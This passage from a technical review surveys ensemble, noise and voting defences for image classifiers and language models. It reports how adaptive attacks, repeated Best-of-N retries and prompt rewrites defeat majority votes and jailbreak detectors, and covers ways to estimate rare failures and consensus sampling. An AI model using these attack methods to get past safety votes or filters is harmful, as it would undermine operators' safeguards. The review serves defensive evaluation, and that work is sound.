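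*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) reports that the same averaging works when the weights are random, and says that research on random defences must check for hidden gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that a standard attack, without averaging, found pictures that fooled every member of a randomised ensemble whose members had the same architecture and ordinary training. More diverse ensembles could mislead that attack, but perturbed copies of one model share their architecture and nearly all of their weights.

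### Ensembles of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations of different defences, rather than repeated copies of one, against an attacker who knew how each worked. Instead of robust accuracy, they report the average length of the alteration the attacker needed.

| Combination | Data | No defence | Strongest squeezing method alone | Combination |
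|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialist classifiers | MNIST | 1.38 | Does not apply | 2.50 |
| Three separate detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Does not apply | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing classifies a picture together with simplified versions of it, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on MNIST against attackers unaware of the defence, but He et al. evaded it on every picture they tried. Their CIFAR-10 results make the combination of squeezing methods look weaker than one of the methods alone, probably because the 0.945 reported for that method overestimates its strength. The pictures that evaded the combination got the same wrong label with and without squeezing, so they should fool the single method too.

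The specialist ensemble is the defence closest to a vote. It combines one general classifier with specialists trained on subsets of the digits, in the hope that no alteration could fool them all. The attacker needed alterations 81% larger than for a single classifier, but they were still small. Every classifier that could vote for the attacker's chosen label did so, so an operator who treated agreement as a sign of safety would have trusted the altered images most.

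The three detectors used a stricter rule, which rejected a picture if any one of them raised an alarm. The attacker still evaded all three with alterations about 60% larger than those needed against an undefended network. Pictures built to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, even though the detectors came from separate research groups and used different methods.

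### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combines predictions from several layers of a single network. It gives the classifier several noisy versions of a picture at different resolutions. It then rescales the layers' predictions and takes the third-highest score for each label, rather than the average, so that one overconfident layer cannot decide the result. Images built to make the network predict a particular label also looked like examples of that label, which researchers often take as a sign of real robustness.

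Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code. They first repeated the original evaluation with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, then designed attacks specifically for this defence. The table compares their results with those for the two random defences from 2018.

| Defence | Data | Robust accuracy in the earlier test | Robust accuracy under an adaptive attack |
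|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | No comparable figure | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The unusual voting rule had hidden more of the system's weakness than the noise had. Attacking a version that simply averaged the layers, then testing the resulting images on the real system, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6%. Averaging over the noise lowered it further to 27.5%, and refinements of standard attack methods accounted for the remaining drop. A complicated voting rule can therefore make a system look robust because the attack can't optimise through the vote count.

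A simple check would have revealed the problem. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues altered the classifier so that every picture had a nearby one with a different label, then ran the original attack on it. The attack found such a picture only 60% of the time.

Attacks can contain mistakes too. Fort discovered that the first version of this re-evaluation allowed alterations up to ten times larger than the agreed limit. The figures above come from the corrected version, which tested 100 pictures.

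### Voting token by token

Results for image models don't transfer directly to language models, because attackers have a harder search when they must change whole tokens. Tests of language-model defences have also been weaker. SmoothLLM, for example, was tested mainly against GCG's suffixes, which are fragile.

Hase and colleagues call their token-by-token vote over noisy embeddings RESTA. They tested it on ready-made jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, produced by GCG, PAIR and random search, which makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that help. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, except in the last two columns, which give the share of IFEval prompts the model handled correctly. IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

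| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA | IFEval, no defence | IFEval, RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | 94 | 7 | 2 | 47.0 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 84.1 | 65.8 | 30.4 | 47.0 | 27.5 |
| Vicuna-13B, random search | 96 | 68 | 44 | 47.0 | 34.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, random search | 69 | 0 | 0 | 38.3 | 36.8 |

RESTA does better than SmoothLLM against all three attacks on Vicuna, but the noise needed for this protection considerably lowers the model's IFEval score. SmoothLLM lowers the score even further, to 24.0%. Weaker noise almost preserves the original score, at 44.4%, but PAIR still succeeds half the time.

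Hase and colleagues tested whether the embedding noise or the token vote was responsible by keeping the vote and replacing the embedding noise with altered characters. GCG then succeeded 44% of the time on Vicuna, so the kind of noise matters a good deal. Their summary of results does not include a run with a single noisy copy, which is needed to measure how much the vote adds.

The attack prompts also predate the defence, so the experiments show that embedding noise disrupts prompts tuned to a noiseless model. This is much easier than resisting an attacker who tunes prompts against RESTA.

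*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that accept pictures and sound. It adds noise to the picture, collects nine replies to noisy copies and one to the original, sorts the ten into two groups by meaning, and returns a typical reply from the larger group. In tests with harmful requests and a picture built to weaken refusals, the method cut the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On LLaVA, success fell from 51% to 17% for fraud but only from 54% to 46% for sexual content. The researchers made one attack picture for each model in advance and did not adapt it to the vote.

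### Searching for a single refusal

The noisy copies can also help detect jailbreaks. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) proposed searching for noise that makes the model refuse. If the search succeeds within a set number of tries, the system treats the prompt as a jailbreak and rejects it. The idea is that a jailbreak usually starts as a request the model refuses, and its author revises it until the model complies. A small disturbance may undo the effect of those revisions and restore the original refusal, whereas a harmless prompt has no original refusal to restore.

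They first tested how noise changes the model's responses by altering the embedding of a token in the prompt at strengths from −30 to 30 in steps of 0.05, about 1,200 settings. For every successful jailbreak they sampled, at least one setting produced a refusal, but no setting did so for the harmless prompts. Changing one number in the embedding worked as well as changing 20, and changes to the last token of the prompt were the most effective.

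Gibberish appeared mostly above a noise strength of 20, in line with the researchers' expectation that strong noise would cause it. They had also expected weak noise to leave the reply unchanged and moderate noise to cause refusals, but below 20 these two outcomes alternated as the strength increased. If noise pushed the model steadily from compliance towards refusal, increasing it in one direction would cross the boundary only once. The small-noise approximation, useful for a single token, is therefore little help in predicting whole replies over this range.

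It also explains why a single refusal can reveal a jailbreak that a majority vote misses. If a fifth of the settings cause a refusal, most copies comply and the vote lets the jailbreak through, but a search soon finds a copy that refuses. Relying on a single refusal works only if noise almost never makes the model refuse harmless prompts.

Lin and colleagues measured both sides of this on three models. Besides the attacks already described, they used I-FSJ, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which develops its own jailbreaking strategies. The figures are percentages of prompts the system flagged.

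| Prompts | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| PAIR | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Random search | 88 | 100 | 98 |
| I-FSJ | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 65 | 68 | 52 |
| Harmless, AlpacaEval | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, IFEval | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The system misses a third to a half of AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts, although the full scan always found a refusal. The practical search tries far fewer settings than the full scan, and the detection rate was still rising at 300 tries.

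False alarms are rare but could still outnumber correct ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, and the system caught 65% of jailbreaks and flagged 1% of harmless prompts, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Both harmless test sets consist of general instructions. A better test would use questions about poisons from a worried parent or about malware from a security student, which are more likely to trigger a refusal under noise.

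The defence uses more computation on honest users' prompts than on most jailbreaks it can detect. The search stops as soon as it finds a refusal, which takes fewer than five tries on average for most detectable jailbreaks. A harmless prompt produces no refusal, so the system uses all its allowed tries before answering.

The finding most relevant to perturbed copies is that refusals became rarer as noise was added to deeper layers. Noise in the model's intermediate layers had to be very strong, and even then it seldom caused a refusal. Lin and colleagues suggest that noise added early grows as it passes through the remaining layers. Copies with noise only in the upper layers, like those used for detecting hallucinations, may therefore miss jailbreaks that embedding noise would catch. The experiment did not test noise in all the weights, which would also reach the early layers.

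### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

Lin and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo directly against defended models, letting the attacks learn from each defence's responses. The defences included SmoothLLM and RESTA, so this is a rare adaptive test of voting defences for language models. Each cell gives the attack success rate (%) for the ordinary attack, then for the adaptive one.

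| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA | Noise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 69 | 55, then 63 | 30, then 36 | 0, then 2 |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 75 | 52, then 52 | 44, then 48 | 26, then 33 |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 31 | 24, then 28 | 20, then 25 | 10, then 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | 31 | 25, then 29 | 22, then 24 | 4, then 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 60 | 53, then 49 | 49, then 46 | 29, then 30 |

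Both voting defences were already weak against these attacks. SmoothLLM did little against PAIR once PAIR could adapt. The noise search held up better, with attack success rising by at most seven points.

These increases are small compared with the collapses seen with image classifiers, but the test was probably less demanding. On Qwen2.5-7B, adapting AutoDAN-Turbo lowered its success rate against the two voting defences by three and four points. A full-strength adaptive attack should never do worse, because an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the ordinary prompts. The drops may be chance, or the attack may have made poor use of information about the defence. Both attacks are also general-purpose and, unlike the averaging attacks on images, don't search specifically for inputs that succeed across most noise draws.

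Nasr and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should test defences against attackers trained on the defended model itself. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) followed that advice in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model for each target. These attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended models.

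Their two defences retrain the model instead of polling copies of it. One teaches it to give the same output for a disguised request as for the plain one. The other, activation consistency training, makes the model's activations for the two requests match just before the reply begins. They tried both defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model processes.

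The learned attackers changed which defence looked better. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed prompt injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against activation training. A learned attacker on a different benchmark succeeded 57.4% and 37.0% of the time, respectively. Against jailbreaks, activation training kept the learned attacker's success rate near zero on three of the five models. Most of the evidence for voting defences is that fixed prompts rarely succeed against them, but low success rates for fixed prompts are a poor guide even to which of two defences is stronger.

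Shah and colleagues did not test noise or voting, and nobody appears to have run a learned attacker against copies with noise in their weights or activations.

### Trying the same prompt again

If a system draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can resubmit a refused prompt. Suppose the system fails with probability q on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one failure in m tries is

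1 − (1 − q)^m.

A failure rate of 1% becomes 63% over 100 tries and 99% over 500.

A vote can make it much harder for an attacker to succeed by retrying, depending on how many copies comply with the prompt. The table shows the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds.

| Share of copies that comply | One noisy copy | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
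| 20% | Almost 100% | 69% | Almost 0 |
| 40% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 88% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

When few copies comply with a jailbreak, even a modest vote stops an attacker who retries many times. When 40% comply, a vote of 101 copies refuses 98% of individual attempts, which looks safe in an ordinary test, but an attacker with 100 attempts will usually succeed. When 60% comply, the first attempt against the same vote succeeds 98% of the time.

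### How repeated attempts add up across prompts

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits many randomly altered versions of a refused prompt and needs only one to succeed. They reported that the success rate follows a power law in the number of tries, which would let an operator test 100 tries and predict the risk from 10,000.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed power law exists, because prompts differ too much in difficulty. If prompt b succeeds with probability q_b on each try, the share of prompts still refused after N tries is

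the average over prompts of (1 − q_b)^N.

The average q does not determine what share of prompts will succeed within a given number of tries. If every prompt has a 1% chance of success on each try, about 63% succeed within 100 tries. If half the prompts have a 2% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but only about 43% succeed. The easier prompts tend to succeed first, so those that remain are increasingly hard.

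In Biroli's model, −ln q_b roughly follows a bell curve across prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted mean is 4.40 and the standard deviation is 1.76. A typical prompt succeeds on 1.2% of tries, so it has an even chance of at least one success after about 56 tries. A prompt two standard deviations harder succeeds on 0.04% of tries and needs about 1,900 for the same chance.

Most of the experiments added Gaussian noise to the prompt's embeddings, with 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 noise draws for each. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 draws per request and predicted the results for 10,000 with less than half the error of an earlier statistical model. The exponent of the supposed power law kept changing, from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred.

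The same measurements give a rough estimate of how many requests most noisy copies would comply with, which the steering experiments left open. Under the fitted distributions, the average chance of compliance exceeds one half for about 14% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1% to 2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and almost none with Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A majority vote over many noisy copies would comply with those requests every time and refuse nearly all the others. For three of the four models, most failures therefore look like the kind that voting removes.

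The 14% for Llama is probably too high, because the judge labelled too many replies as harmful. When people reviewed a sample from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they agreed with only 14% of that judge's "unsafe" labels. They agreed with 79% of those from a stricter judge, which found no unsafe reply to some requests in 10,000 draws. Both sets of labels fit the model's general shape, but the estimated rates depend heavily on the judge. They also depend on the noise level, which Biroli chose separately for each model to produce a low but measurable rate of compliance.

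### Searching for a better prompt

Retrying a prompt doesn't change its underlying chance of success. Attacks such as PAIR instead revise the prompt in response to the replies, and Biroli explicitly excludes them from the model. Against a vote, these attacks search for a prompt that most copies will comply with.

The formula for repeated tries still roughly estimates the risk if m now counts different prompts. Suppose one rewrite in 200 gets most of the copies to comply. An attacker who tries 200 unrelated rewrites has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and an attacker who learns from the replies should need fewer tries. Adding copies would only make such a rewrite succeed more consistently. To make these rewrites rarer, an operator has to change how the individual copies respond, for example by training them to treat a disguised request like the plain one.

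## Rare failures: how to measure them and which voting rules expose them

A vote complies with a jailbreak when most of its copies do, so an operator needs to know how common prompts that jailbreak most copies are. The average attack success rate can't show this because, as with the steered copies, the same average can come from rare noise draws, which a vote suppresses, or from rare requests that jailbreak most copies, which it doesn't.

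### What zero failures prove

A safety test may find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if all n trials pass, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence, a bound known as the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, and ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million trials, all of which must pass.

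With perturbed copies, the number of trials depends on which failure rate is being estimated. If an operator sends 100 harmful requests to 1,000 copies each and all 100,000 replies are refusals, the average compliance rate on those 100 requests is below about 0.003%. But for other requests of the same kind, the operator has only 100 trials, so up to 3% of them could still defeat most copies. Adding copies doesn't reduce that 3%. The rule of three also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests that matter, so it doesn't apply to prompts chosen by an attacker.

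Sending each request only once has the opposite weakness, because it misses failures that are rare on any one request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 plain harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. A vote would suppress most of these failures, since almost all the other replies to the same request are refusals.

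Biroli separated the effect of embedding noise from that of sampling by using 100 noise draws for each prompt and 300 sampled replies for each draw. For a typical prompt to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted values imply an average compliance rate of 1.3%, but about a quarter of the noise draws produce 94% of the harmful replies. A test with only a few fixed draws could easily miss those draws. For Gemma-2-9B, the median draw has a rate of 5.2% and the average is 4.9%, so the choice of draw hardly matters.

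### Estimating failures too rare to sample

At a failure rate of one in 100 million, random testing needs 100 million replies on average to find one failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need fewer runs. They studied how often a random input would make a tiny transformer of one to four layers choose a particular next token. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs.

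Importance sampling did best. It draws samples from an altered distribution in which the failure is more common, then multiplies each failure by

(its probability under the original distribution) / (its probability under the altered one).

Suppose a failure occurs with probability 1 in 10,000, and the alteration makes every version of it 1,000 times more likely. About 50 of 500 samples will then be failures. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. Taking 500 samples without the alteration would probably have found no failures.

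The method's estimate can be badly wrong if the altered distribution misses some of the ways to fail. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens, a search over inputs often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Another method, which extrapolates from the model's activations, avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Their own method, which also works in the activations, was generally more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the extrapolation method could score better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily.

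The choice of penalty for estimation errors matters a lot. The one Wu and Hilton used is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. An operator deciding whether to release a model would presumably set this quite high.

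Perturbed copies can supply the altered distribution. Angell and colleagues steer the model's activations towards harmful answers, sample from the steered copy, and reweight the results to estimate how often the unsteered model would give such answers. Their estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They compared against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and excluded requests where none of these samples was a failure, so the comparison doesn't cover their smallest estimates.

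*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights instead. The training makes a chosen event more likely and penalizes moving too far from the base model. On events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, with training included. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, 128 samples per estimate gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The largest model tested has 2.6 billion parameters.

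These two methods measure how often a model fails on one fixed prompt. The operator of a vote hardly needs to know that rate precisely. If each copy independently complies with a prompt once in 10,000 tries, a vote of 11 copies will practically never comply, even if that rate is off by a factor of 16. The operator does need to know how many prompts more than half the copies comply with.

Rewording a request can raise the chance of a harmful answer from nearly zero to almost one half. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to elicit harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.02% to 45%. If independent copies complied at those higher rates, a majority vote of 11 copies would comply 6% of the time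 for Llama and 37% for Qwen.

### Forecasting how many prompts defeat most copies

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then estimate the share of queries for which this probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, when no query in the test set does. The reliability of a majority vote depends on almost exactly this share.

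Let Q(n) be the probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C/nᶜ,

and fit the constants C and c to the ten riskiest queries in the test. For example, suppose one query in 100 reaches 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the formula shrinks it by a quarter again for each further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 should then reach 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 should reach 2%. By the same formula, only about one query in 100 billion would reach 50%, but that is an extrapolation far beyond anything they tested.

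Their tests used generated queries about 19 dangerous substances and four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To save computation, they measured the probability of a revealing keyword after the start of a harmful answer instead of judging whole replies. They forecast the share of queries above a threshold from 100 to 1,000 queries, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six to seven. A simpler statistical model was off by three to four orders of magnitude. They also forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34% of all the forecasts were too low.

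An operator could apply the same method to perturbed copies by measuring the share of copies that comply with each request, but nobody appears to have done this. The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt. The forecast could also miss a small, separate group of prompts that makes every copy comply, because ten queries from a small test may include none of them.

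Another approach estimates the rate of a rare failure in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the prompts with the worst responses, search near them for prompts with even worse responses, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps a tenth of the prompts and 30% of the last group fail, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

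This requires a graded measure of failure, which a single refusal doesn't provide. The number of copies that comply could serve as one. A search could look for prompts that two of 11 copies comply with, then four, then six. But an attacker could also use these counts to learn how to defeat the vote, so an operator should probably keep them private.

### Eleven copies under five rules

A lone refusal loses a majority vote, although earlier experiments with embedding noise found that settings that trigger a refusal are interleaved with settings that don't. Suppose each of 11 copies refuses a certain jailbreak 30% of the time and wrongly refuses a certain harmless request 2% of the time. A majority vote needs six refusals to refuse a request, while the rule "refuse if any copy refuses" needs one. If the copies are independent, the binomial formula used for SmoothLLM gives the chance of reaching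 each threshold.

Correlation changes the results considerably. The last two columns of the table keep the same average refusal rates but concentrate the refusals on certain requests. Each copy refuses 60% of the time on half of the jailbreaks and never on the other half. For harmless requests, each copy refuses half the time on 4% of them and never on the rest. This makes the correlation between two copies' verdicts 0.43 for jailbreaks and 0.49 for harmless requests.

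| Rule | Jailbreaks refused, independent | Harmless refused, independent | Jailbreaks refused, correlated | Harmless refused, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 30% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Majority | 7.8% | Almost none | 38% | 2% |
| Refuse if at least 3 refuse | 69% | 0.1% | 50% | 3.9% |
| Refuse if at least 2 refuse | 89% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Refuse if any refuses | 98% | 20% | 50% | 4% |

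For independent copies, majority voting is the worst rule here against this jailbreak, and worse than using a single copy. "Refuse if any refuses" blocks nearly all attempts but also refuses a fifth of harmless requests. Requiring two refusals lowers the share of attempts blocked by nine percentage points and cuts false refusals to 2%, the same rate as for a single copy.

With correlated copies, no rule can refuse more than 50% of the jailbreaks, because no copy ever refuses the other half. The false refusal rate under the strictest rule also falls from 20% to 4%, because the false refusals now cluster on a few requests. If the copies were identical, all five rules would refuse 30% of the jailbreaks and have a false refusal rate of 2%.

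With fresh noise for each query, even a 98% block rate gives an attacker an 87% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a rule that comes with a proof. It combines k models, of which the operator assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it picks a model at random, generates a reply, and calculates the probability that each of the k models would have given that exact reply. It accepts the reply with probability

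(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

After R rejected replies, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models each give a harmful reply once in a million times, while the third gives it 90% of the time. Picking a model at random produces the reply 30% of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 accepts the reply only about once in every 300,000 times it comes up, so the chance of returning it in any one round is about one in a million.

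Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any prompt and any definition of "unsafe", the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With R = 10, the limit in the example is one in 100,000.

How often the system abstains depends on overlap, the extent to which the safe models give the same replies with similar probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. This limit is 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for 50, but 50 rounds also allow five times as much risk as ten.

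Copies of one model should overlap substantially if the noise is small and they sample their replies. The assumption that enough of them are safe on the prompt in question is harder to satisfy. If every copy complies with a jailbreak 95% of the time, the proof limits the risk only to R × 95%, which is too high to be useful. If the copies are identical, the system accepts every reply in the first round and behaves exactly like the base model. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in many of the models, than against jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks already work on many separately trained models.

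A committee of different models can do much better than its weakest member. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* tested prompt injections against models acting as judges. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3% of the time against a majority vote of seven different models. The thesis credits the variety of the models. Voting over independent copies of Gemma would have made the result worse, because Gemma was wrong more often than right. If each of seven copies failed 73.8% of the time on every attack, the majority would fail 92% of the time.

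Greedy decoding creates another problem, because each copy gives one reply with certainty. If all the copies word their refusals differently, their replies don't overlap, so the system always abstains. An operator could avoid this by applying the rule to the labels "refuse" and "comply" instead. With 11 greedy copies and s = 6, the rule never goes against the majority, but it abstains more often when the margin is narrow. With four rounds, it abstains 48% of the time on a 6–5 split, 6% on an 8–3 split and never on a unanimous vote. With s = 1, it returns a label only if all the copies agree.

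### What abstention costs

A system that abstains too often is of little use. Kalai and colleagues tested their method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. The system abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. It never returned a picture with a hidden number, but with only 30 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10% by the rule of three (they report 12%, from a two-sided interval). The two sources that hid nothing were the same model, so their outputs overlapped perfectly. The system would abstain more with separately trained models.

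*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports much worse figures from simulated groups of safe and unsafe models. Consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time when unsafe models were in the minority and 83% when they colluded. The paper proposes a variant that never abstains. After R rejections, it uses a second rule to choose which rejected reply to return.

In the first simulated setting, the variant returned a reply from a safe model 83% of the time, compared with 20% for the original method. But this measure counts every abstention as a failure. It also ignores whether a reply is harmful, and an unsafe model can give a harmless reply. The variant's safety proof assumes that the system almost never runs out of rounds. The 72% abstention rate means that consensus sampling ran out of rounds in most simulated cases, so the proof offers little assurance there.

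Abstaining when copies disagree can also give up many answers for little benefit. On Ding's science questions, abstaining below 80% agreement would have left 23% of the questions unanswered without removing the many errors on which the samples agreed. No comparable figures seem to exist for refusals by internally perturbed copies. The drawbacks also depend on what happens after an abstention. Passing the prompt to a person takes time, while falling back on the base model removes the protection whenever the base model complies.

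### What a test of a voted system should report

Nobody appears to have published a reporting standard for voted systems. The evidence above suggests five things to record:

- the share of copies that fail on each input, with the number of inputs and copies, since the average hides whether failures are concentrated
- the vote margin on each input, because a 6–5 refusal is much easier to overturn than an 11–0 refusal
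- the minority's answers, which show whether a stricter rule would have caught the failure
- the base model's result on the same inputs, including those it handled correctly and the vote got wrong
- the cost, including computation, delay, abstentions and false refusals on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

An operator who saves every copy's verdict can later compute the result of any threshold rule without rerunning the models. The report should give the judge's error rate, because a few mislabelled replies can look like a rare failure.

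Such a test need not take much computation. Suppose an operator sends 300 harmful requests to ten randomly drawn copies each, which takes 3,000 replies. If half of all possible copies would comply with a request, the chance that none of the ten does is 0.1%. The operator can then try another 100 copies on just the requests where at least one copy complied, and so estimate the share of copies that comply with each request to within about ten percentage points. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest drawing no more samples for queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. If no request has a complying majority, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of similar requests that do. The operator would still need a second test with prompts that an attacker has tuned against the vote.
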